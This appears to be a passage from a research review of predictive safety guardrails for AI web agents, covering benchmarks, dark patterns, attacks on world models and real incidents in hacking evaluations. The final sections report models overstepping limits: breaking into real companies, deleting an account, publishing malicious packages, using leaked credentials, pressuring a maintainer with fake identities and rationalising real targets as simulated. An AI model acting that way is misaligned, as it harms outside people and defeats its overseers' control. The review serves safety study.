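WebSynthesis, a web world model, was slightly less extreme. It let 598 of the 600 safe actions proceed and wrongly executed only two unsafe ones, but it blocked all 409 actions that it should have asked about. Overall accuracy hides this failure, because about 86% of its decisions were correct. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each of the three kinds of decision, was only 66.5%. With this model as a guardrail, the user in Lisbon might get no ticket when one question would have resolved the problem.

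Larger and newer models were not necessarily better. On a subset of 300 cases, GPT-5.6 executed 11.3% of the unsafe actions and Claude Opus 4.8 executed 12.9%. They asked a question in only 14.6% and 4.9%, respectively, of the cases that called for one. Hu and colleagues used different prompts and settings for these models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them against the others, but they are still evidence that a more capable model does not solve the problem by itself.

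Another experiment tested how much the forecast contributes to the decision. Two models made the decision from the original case, a saved forecast, or both.

| Model | Original case only | Forecast only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, balanced accuracy | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 61.0% | 67.1% |

The forecast alone was a poor substitute for the page and the policy. Llama executed 16.0% of the unsafe actions when it had only the forecast, and none when it had the original case. Adding the forecast to the original case made Llama's decisions worse, mostly because Llama asked less often, and made little difference to Qwen's. This is strong evidence against a guardrail that passes on only the predicted page. It is less relevant to systems such as SafePred, which use larger models and specifically ask them to identify rule violations.

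Researchers wrote 54% of the test set's 3,000 cases to fill gaps in existing collections, and a single reviewer checked all the labels. A case's wording and risk category partly reveal the right answer, so a model can score well without understanding permission. The error rates therefore apply to these cases, not to the live web.

### Training a model to preserve the evidence

If forecasts fail because they leave out the decisive fact, one remedy is to train models to include it. Hu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measured how many of the words in a reference description of the evidence also appeared in the model's description. The table shows the results on a separate set of 1,000 cases.

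| Stage | Llama: evidence | Llama: correct when it should ask | Qwen: evidence | Qwen: correct when it should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.2% | 48.9% | 16.3% | 4.3% |
| After initial training | 48.6% | 4.3% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
| After final training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 30.0% |

Llama learned to describe the evidence and stopped asking altogether. Qwen improved on both measures, so the training does not always have this effect.

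A model can recognise the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. An unverified source and an unconfirmed payment are both reasons for concern, but one may call for blocking the action and the other for asking a question. The training data may have biased Llama towards blocking in both cases, since BLOCK was the right answer in two-thirds of its 30,000 examples and ASK in fewer than one in seven. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

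After training, Llama could still partly distinguish cases that called for a question from cases that called for a block. A model scores each option before it writes a decision. In about 93% of pairs containing one case of each kind, Llama's scores favoured asking more strongly in the case that called for a question. It still nearly always chose BLOCK because that option scored higher overall. When the researchers adjusted how the scores translate into a decision, without retraining the model, balanced accuracy rose from 66.3% to 95.2%.

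Combining the scores of the trained Llama and Qwen models gave a balanced accuracy of 96.2% on the 3,000 test cases, with no unsafe actions executed. But the combination failed a more demanding test of 30 groups of three nearly identical cases. Within each group, only the policy or the state of the user's permission changed, so that the right answer was EXECUTE in one case, ASK in another and BLOCK in the third. The combination got all three right in only 9% of the groups, compared with 73% for the original, untrained Llama.

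The high overall score probably came partly from recognising the type of situation. A model can learn that phishing should usually be blocked and that a payment usually requires asking the user, without taking into account whether this user has already approved this payment. Web agents need to make that distinction, because clicking "Pay now" may be acceptable only after the user has agreed to the Light fare.

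### Pages built to mislead

An attacker can also deliberately hide facts from a world model. If an agent relies on the model to approve its actions, the attacker can try to propose an action whose harm depends on something the model is likely to predict incorrectly. If the model predicts a harmless result, the agent proceeds.

*False Prophets* reports that attempts to cause wrong predictions succeeded up to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of gap exploited. This figure counts any difference from the real output, including harmless ones, so it is not a rate of successful attacks. The paper does not include a complete attack, and it reports that no publicly available agent was known to rely on such a model. But an attacker may be able to try many times and needs to succeed only once.

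Some tricks fool one world model more often than another. When the researchers placed instructions to the model inside the scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the output correctly 96% of the time, compared with 55% for Meta's model. Better training could reduce this weakness, but it cannot give a model facts it has no way to observe. The researchers advise developers to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted, and to limit what each can do.

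Ordinary shops can mislead an agent without attacking it. They can use "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, cite a study in which such patterns worked on six web agents 41% of the time on average. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a product, and the shop adds a warranty to the basket. Checking out is the right next step, but it would also buy the warranty.

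Blocking the checkout would protect the user's money but leave the errand unfinished. The researchers' system, Veer, removes the warranty and then lets the agent continue:

1. Veer works out from the user's original instruction what the user has authorised. Nothing the agent later reads on a page can extend this.
2. Before each action, it predicts the consequences from the current page and its record of earlier pages.
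3. If the user has authorised those consequences, the agent proceeds. If Veer is uncertain, it gathers more evidence, and it stops the action if that does not help.
4. If the consequences go beyond what the user authorised, Veer decides what to change and what to leave alone. It plans the whole correction before it changes anything on the site.
5. It carries out the plan one step at a time and checks the live page after each step. If a step does not have the expected effect, Veer discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

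Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two collections of deceptive pages, TrickyArena and WebDecept. In the table, "deceived" is the share of runs in which at least one dark pattern worked, and "safe" is the share in which the agent finished the task and no dark pattern worked.

| Test | No defence: deceived | No defence: safe | SafePred: deceived | SafePred: safe | Veer: deceived | Veer: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
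| TrickyArena, one dark pattern | 29.5% | 60.2% | 28.4% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several dark patterns | 54.4% | 38.2% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 14.7% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept | 37.5% | 28.6% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 0.3% | 41.0% |

SafePred hardly reduced deception here, though another set of rules might have worked better. Veer's rate of safe completion on WebDecept is low partly because 90 of the test's 315 cases have no specified safe way to finish. Of the other 225 cases, Veer completed 57.3% safely and was deceived in none.

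Most of Veer's benefit came from correcting the real page and checking the result. Planning the corrections in advance helped a little. When the researchers made Veer block actions instead of correcting the page, safe completion on the first test fell from 85.2% to 50.0%. When they let it make corrections without planning them, safe completion fell only to 80.7%, a difference of four runs in 88.

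This approach works because the corrections are reversible. If Veer removes the wrong item from the basket, it can see the mistake and put the item back, but it cannot correct a payment in the same way. Veer also has to infer the user's wishes from the instruction, so it could remove travel insurance the airline had added but would have no reason to object to the Light ticket.

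## Does rehearsal make agents safer, and what does it cost?

A guardrail can forecast a harm correctly and still fail to prevent it, because the agent may ignore or misread the warning. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much power the forecast had over the agent, measured how well models foresee risks, and tested whether agents use the forecast's content. Their tests involved office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks, not web browsing, so the figures may not apply to web agents.

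### Advice or a gate

Zhao and colleagues compared three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent chooses an action and the environment carries it out.
- **Prediction as advice.** The agent can ask a world model about an action before taking it. It decides for itself whether to ask and whether to follow the answer.
- **Prediction as a gate.** The software sends proposed actions to the world model before they can take effect. If the predicted risk is too high, the software blocks the action, gives the agent the reasons and asks for another proposal, which it checks again.

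Like SafePred's, the world model predicts the immediate result of an action and summarises what could go wrong later. Each agent ran on one of four models: GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash. In the main tests, the same model chose the actions and made the predictions.

The workflows come from a benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and online shopping, all on imitation services. The requests are harmless, but each task includes tools and records that the agent has no permission to use. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent uses a forbidden tool, opens a record outside its task or gives information to someone who should not have it.

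The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 simulated scenarios with 388 risks. The agent has to deal with each risk at the right moment. If it puts an apple on a stained plate and wipes the plate afterwards, it fails the test even though the final scene looks fine.

### Safer workflows, mixed results in the household

On the workflows, the gate raised the safety score of all four models, while advice raised it for two and lowered it for two.

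| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

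Small differences in this table mean little, because three runs of Qwen without forecasts gave safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. But advice probably did lower Qwen's safety score, since the drop also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the world model. Across the three comparisons, the drop ranged from 3.4 to 5.9 points.

Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of workflow runs, depending on the model. They changed their next action about 90% of the time after receiving it, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%. Changing an action in response to a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become safer.

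Transcripts suggest that agents can treat a favourable forecast as reassurance that an action is safe. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the world model on whether to file it. The world model predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of a rule on access to neighbouring cases. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is.

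The household results were less favourable to the gate. Here "safe success" means the agent completed the task and the test confirmed it had handled the risks. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Safe success: no prediction | Safe success: advice | Safe success: gate | Task success: no prediction | Task success: advice | Task success: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
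| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

Only Gemini clearly benefited. These figures are noisy. Terra never asked for a forecast in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, so either chance or the mere offer of advice must have caused the difference. GLM's loss of 7.1 points with the gate is not much larger.

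The gate may have done better on workflows because of the kind of risk involved. About three-quarters of the risks in Lu and colleagues' scenarios require the agent to do something after a risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking. A gate can stop an agent from opening a forbidden record, but blocking actions is an awkward way to make it do something it has forgotten.

Even a correct block can fail to prevent harm. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked this and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching off that strip. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although it still identified the strip as live. The gate let the action through, and the agent failed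 both the safety check and the task.

### The cost in computation

The gate used far more computation than the other settings because it calls the world model repeatedly, resends the history and rules with each call, and makes the agent rethink blocked actions. The table gives the average number of tokens per task.

| Setting | Workflows | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 134,711 | 44,681 |
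| Advice | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Gate | 850,448 | 140,806 |

The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as the agent alone on workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household. Advice added almost no tokens in the household because the agents hardly ever asked for it. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, the gate would add about 72 cents to each workflow task. That is negligible for an agent handling a large payment but substantial for one that looks up opening hours thousands of times a day.

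### Risks several steps ahead

The case for rehearsal is strongest when harm comes later, since an ordinary check can already catch a plainly dangerous action. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested how well seven models foresee risks in recorded runs. Each model received the history up to some point and a proposed action, and had to predict whether that action would break a safety rule and whether later actions in the same run would. The predictions covered up to six actions in workflow runs and three in household runs, including the proposed one.

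Several models missed many more risks beyond the first action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 90% accurate but catches none of the risks. Recall, the share of risks caught, is a more useful measure for a guardrail.

Predicting one step at a time did not reliably solve this. Over six actions in workflows, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall when it predicted each step in turn than when it judged the sixth action directly, but it caught fewer risks. Giving the models complete safety rules often increased the share of risks they caught. With only general guidance about household safety, they could be accurate overall and still miss many risks.

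This test requires more than a guardrail needs. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with people's names in it and then confirms that the job is done. Only the third action counts as risky. A model that predicts the disclosure one action too early or too late gets the timing wrong, though its warning could still prevent the harm. The model also has to predict what the agent will do next. The drop in recall shows that models have difficulty predicting when an agent will break a rule, but it probably overstates how often they would fail to predict the violation at all.

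A guardrail trained on labelled risks can give early warnings on familiar tasks. Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on. The figure was only 34.8% on ASSE-Security, which it had not seen in training. Many harms in that benchmark are immediate, often leaving less time for a warning.

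### What happens when the forecast is wrong on purpose

If forecasts make an agent safer because they contain information about what will happen, corrupting them should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the gate's feedback in five ways. In the first four, they deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler, or replaced it with unrelated text such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." In the fifth, they inverted the forecast, so the gate blocked actions the world model predicted would be safe and allowed those it predicted would be risky.

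With unrelated text in place of the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The agent no longer learned why the software had blocked an action, but it still had to stop and propose something else. This suggests that some of the safety gain comes from the interruption, whether or not the agent understands what would go wrong. The explanation mainly helped Qwen finish the task.

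The inverted forecasts gave a more extreme result. The table also includes a version of the gate that used real sandbox outcomes instead of forecasts.

| Gate feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
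| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox outcome | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

Qwen got the highest safety score of the four versions when its forecasts were inverted, but it completed almost nothing. Most actions an agent proposes are safe, so an inverted gate blocks most of them. Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions an agent takes, so an agent can score well by doing very little. On the flight errand, an agent that never reached the payment page would have a perfect safety record but would not buy the ticket.

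Forecasts may still be useful despite both results. In the four milder tests, the software kept the world model's original judgement of whether an action was risky, so the forecast still determined which actions to block. Gemini also responded differently from Qwen. When the researchers removed the explanation, damaged it or replaced it with unrelated text, both Gemini's safety and its task completion fell, so it seems to have used the content. A cleaner test would block the same number of actions at random. If safety rose just as much, the interruption alone would explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test.

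The normal gate also improves results when task completion counts. Liu and colleagues multiply the safety score by a measure that consists mostly of task completion, so an idle agent gets a low overall score. A rough version of this, multiplying safety by completion, gives Qwen a score of 64 without a gate, 70 with the normal gate and 12 with the inverted one. For the other three models, the normal gate adds about two points. These gains are much smaller than the gains in the safety score alone.

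Interruptions can also make an agent safer simply by prompting it to think about hazards. Lu and colleagues tested this without a world model by asking agents to identify risks before planning. Safety improved by 9.3% on average and task success fell by 9.4%. A single instruction may therefore produce much of the same tradeoff between safety and task completion as a predictive gate, with far less computation.

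### Correct outcomes and later mistakes

In the sandbox version, the researchers copied the environment's current state, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the available safety rules, so the feedback was correct for that one action. If poor forecasts were the main problem, this gate should have worked much better than the normal one.

When the agents saw real outcomes instead of forecasts, Gemini's safety score rose by about 10 points and its task completion rose slightly. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores barely changed. All three agents still broke rules later in their runs.

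A correct result for one action can omit a harm that appears only later, such as the loss on the Light ticket if the meeting moves. The agent may also fail to apply what it learned from one check five actions later. Better forecasts would help in some cases, as Gemini's result shows, but the agent also has to remember a warning and change its plan.

### Agents that do not ask, or misread the answer

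Another weakness of advice is that the agent has to decide when to seek it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that can process images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake on a grid, pushing boxes, finding a way through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. For these tasks, the world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate.

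Six of the nine models completed fewer tasks when they could consult the world model, two completed slightly more, and one showed no change. The table gives each model's average success rate over the four kinds of task and the share of tasks in which it consulted the world model at least once.

| Model | Consulted the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
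| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Llama-4-Maverick consulted the simulator in nearly every task and its performance dropped the most, so frequent use does not solve the problem. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell further on every kind of task. Agents that called the simulator more often also tended to do worse. Task difficulty partly explains this correlation, because a stuck agent has more reason to call the simulator.

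The agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress. In other cases, they misinterpreted the result or used it to confirm a guess they had already made. The researchers put the rate of misuse at about 15%, but the exact shares are uncertain because they used GPT-4o to identify the reasons for success and failure. They recommend that an agent simulate several options and compare them, as WebDreamer does, instead of asking whether its favourite is acceptable.

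Some of the loss may also come from the step limit, because simulated and real actions both count towards it in the procedure the researchers describe. An agent that spends ten steps on simulation has ten fewer in which to reach the goal. A web agent with a generous limit would be less affected, though simulation would still use time and tokens.

These tests measured task success, not safety. An agent that hesitates at the edge of a hole in the ice has done something useful even if it fails the task by running out of steps. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a better world model would be enough. GPT-5 never consulted the simulator on visual questions, where the simulator was a video generator that sometimes produced poor pictures. A designer who wants a particular purchase checked has to build the check into the software.

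### Why the developers report larger gains

Papers introducing predictive guardrails report much better results. SafePred brought rule-following to nearly 100% on both of its benchmarks and raised task completion. DreamGuard preserved most of an agent's task performance. Several design differences could explain the gap.

The most important difference may be that SafePred makes the agent revise its overall plan after blocking an action, though both it and the gate that Zhao and colleagues tested can suggest a safer action. When Chen and colleagues removed the plan revision from SafePred, rule-following on tasks with long-term risks fell to 93.2%, the same as with no guardrail. When they instead removed the explanation and suggested alternative, the agent followed the rules in all of these tasks but completed only 15.9% of them. That resembles Qwen's behaviour after it received unrelated text.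 The full system's reported completion rate of 35.0% is impossible with 44 tasks and matches its rate for the whole benchmark, so the size of the drop in completion is uncertain.

The models also differed. In SafePred's main tests, a GPT-4o agent received advice from a newer model, Qwen3-Max, which served as a separate world model. In most of the later tests, the agent received forecasts from a copy of itself, which may miss the same risks the agent missed when choosing an action. Newer agents may also gain less from forecasts because they anticipate some risks without them. In one of the household runs without forecasts, for example, the agent switched off a fan before cleaning it.

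The tests also covered different harms. WASP consists of prompt injections, a kind of attack the guardrail's rules described. A planted instruction to abandon the task is fairly easy to recognise once a rule mentions it. The workflow tasks involve subtler errors, such as using a permitted tool on the wrong person's record. The safety score for the workflow tasks also drops with each violation, whereas the developers scored each task as a whole on whether it had followed the rules.

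DreamGuard stops the agent directly instead of giving it a forecast to interpret, so the agent can't misread the advice. But its ablations also show that a high safety rate can come with many false alarms. Without the component that tracks how a run develops, DreamGuard caught 100% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security but interrupted 73.7% of safe ones.

SafePred has done worse in independent tests than in its developers' own. When Lin and colleagues ran it on four other benchmarks, it caught between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs. They were promoting a competing system and may not have tuned SafePred as carefully as its developers would have. Still, two research groups have now failed to find gains as large or as consistent as its developers reported, which suggests that the gains depend heavily on the agent, the rules and the task.

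### When rehearsal is worth its cost

A designer can use these findings to decide which actions to rehearse. Five quantities matter, besides the loss L that an error would cause:

- p, the probability that a proposed action is a harmful error;
- c, the share of such errors that rehearsal catches and the agent then avoids;
- R, the cost of one rehearsal, including the delay;
- f, the share of correct actions that the guardrail wrongly blocks;
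- B, the cost of each wrongful block, such as the user's time or a missed offer.

Without rehearsal, the average loss per action is p × L. Rehearsal prevents a share c of it, which saves p × c × L. It costs R every time. Correct actions make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the guardrail blocks a share f of those at a cost of B each. Rehearsal therefore pays when

p × c × L > R + (1 − p) × f × B.

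Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of proposed actions are errors, and that rehearsal prevents 60% of them but also blocks 5% of correct actions. Each wrongly blocked action costs $10, and each rehearsal costs $0.20. The right-hand side is then 0.20 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 10, or about $0.69.

| Loss from an error | Average saving per action | Average cost per action | Worth rehearsing? |
|---|---|---|---|
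| $400 | 0.03 × 0.6 × 400 = $7.20 | $0.69 | Yes |
| $0.50 | 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.50 = $0.009 | $0.69 | No |

The break-even loss is about $38. At these rates, an agent should rehearse a $400 payment but not a click that could waste a few seconds. Wrongful blocks account for $0.49 of the $0.69, so a model that blocks fewer safe actions would help more than a cheaper one. The assumed 5% rate of wrongful blocks is realistic, since SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in Chen and colleagues' test on WASP.

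Rehearsing every action could disrupt many tasks even if each check rarely blocked a harmless action. If a booking has 29 harmless actions and one payment, and each harmless action has a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 77% of bookings would include at least one wrongful block. Checking only the payment would avoid this, but the software would have to recognise which actions are consequential, which is difficult.

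The hardest quantity to estimate is c. It depends on whether the guardrail predicts the harm and whether the agent responds well. If the guardrail detects 80% of errors and the agent corrects half of those, c is 40%. It can be negative if favourable forecasts lead the agent to skip checks it would otherwise have made, which is one possible explanation for Qwen's lower safety score with advice.

An average c can also hide errors that rehearsal never catches. If the forecast for the Light ticket always leaves out the refund condition, c is zero for that mistake, and rehearsal is not worthwhile however expensive the ticket is.

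## Does behaviour in a copy predict behaviour on the live web?

Most evidence about web agents' safety comes from replicas, simulators and sandboxes, because researchers can't let an agent make harmful mistakes on real sites. This evidence applies to the live web only if agents perform about as well there as in the copy and behave the same way when they meet an obstacle or a forbidden shortcut. An agent can satisfy one condition without the other. It might book flights as reliably on the real site as on the replica, but use other people's accounts without permission only when it thinks the site is fake.

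### Scores on live websites

For *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, to test whether web agents were as capable as earlier results suggested. People judged whether each agent had succeeded. Success rates were far below those reported earlier on WebVoyager, an older test. Many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7.

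This gap shows that a high score on one set of sites may not carry over to another. It does not measure the difference between copies and live sites, because WebVoyager also uses real websites. A score on a handful of replicas may also fail to carry over to other sites, and replicas lack the bot defences and changing layouts of live sites.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports later results on the same benchmark for 12 language models, using two agent programs, SeeAct and Browser-Use. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, completing 42.3% of the tasks for $171. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 came second, completing 40.0% for $1,577. With 300 tasks, chance can move a score near 40% by five or six points in either direction, so these results do not establish which leading agent was best. They date from October 2025, and newer models probably do better.

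Replica scores may not even rank agents correctly. Without rehearsal, Shen and colleagues' agent did better than Gu and colleagues' on the VisualWebArena replicas, but on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web it completed about half the share of tasks that Gu and colleagues' agent did. The two studies did not use the same tasks, so live conditions may not explain the reversal. A cleaner test would give one agent the same tasks on a real site and on a copy of it, which neither study did.

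How often an agent can complete its tasks also affects what a test shows about safety. The designers of a replica usually make sure that its tasks can be completed. On a live site, a seat may have sold out or the site may block the agent, which then has to decide whether to stop. A test in which this seldom happens provides little evidence of what the agent would decide, and most of the incidents below began with a task that the agent could not complete as intended.

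### Exercises with an open connection

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have gained internet access. Anthropic found three break-ins at outside organisations, involving six runs.

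All six runs were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but it had misunderstood its supplier, Irregular, and the models did have access. Nobody had specified where the models were allowed to look.

These accidents are unusually informative because the models had strong reason to think they were in a copy of the web but were on the live one. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

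| Model | Runs | How it explained the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | An elaborate simulation of the internet | Continued until the session ended |
| Internal research model | 1 | A sealed replica of the internet, with targets meant for other participants | Stopped after recognising a real company |
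| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Continued until it had used up its tokens |

After failing to break into the fictional company, Opus 4.7 found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real, but treated it as a legitimate target because the exercise environment could reach it. In one run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

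Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs. It wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Fifteen outside systems installed the software before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software automatically, but the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter its owner's database.

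The internal research model ran tests to determine what environment it was running in, analysed the results at length and reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic had it repeat this stage, it reached the same wrong answer 75% of the time.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as mainly an operational failure, on the grounds that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

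### What made the models stop

To find out why the models had continued, Anthropic restarted them from points in the recorded runs, often after editing what they had just read, and observed what they did next. It first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, and found that it could when it examined the evidence outside the task. Separate copies of the model looked at each computer response from the run in isolation and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way.

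The researchers then added more evidence that the internet was real, just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence.

Telling the model directly that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software as planned. But in 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

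Reminders about the rules lost much of their effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but in only 40% when that message was three turns old. This suggests that a spending limit in a user's first message could lose some of its effect by the time an agent reaches the payment page, and that software should repeat the limit there. The figures come from a hacking exercise, so the effect on a flight booking may be smaller.

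Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission changed its behaviour, but further signs that its target was real made little difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in 67% after reading a record showing that the company was long established. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that it had no permission, though it had apparently not considered the question during the run.

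The internal research model had seemed the most encouraging case because it stopped unprompted, but that outcome was partly luck. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of still being active after 100, though Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

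Anthropic had far more success when it told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay with this instruction, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, but the command for ending the task did not work. A web agent should therefore have a working way to report that a task is impossible, and its training should not treat such a report as a failure.

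### Runs with deliberate internet access

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did in such tests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

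| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate of about one run in 12 combines roughly one in five for Mythos 5 with none for most of the other models. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

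In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI warned that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so they seemed to the agent impossible to solve within the intended scope. But an agent also went beyond that scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

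In August, AISI could not determine when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. AISI (2026) and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published follow-up investigations on 23 October. Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers, but according to the Associated Press, the company found it "very difficult to shift" the model away from the attack once it had begun.

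Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI's own findings were similar. The model often acknowledged that it could harm a real person unconnected to the test, then continued. It also frequently described real targets as simulated. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

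These results seem to conflict with the September experiment, in which a direct statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its software. Timing may explain the difference. In September, the researchers inserted the statement before the model had committed to its plan, whereas the October findings concern an attack already under way. This would fit the pattern of reminders losing their effect as the model continued, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

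### Mistaken belief or persistence

The agents may have done harm because they mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic had given its models false information about the internet connection. When researchers inserted a statement that the situation was real into the internal model's reasoning, the model backed off in every replay. In Irregular's exercises, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google reports that the model had taken the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases.

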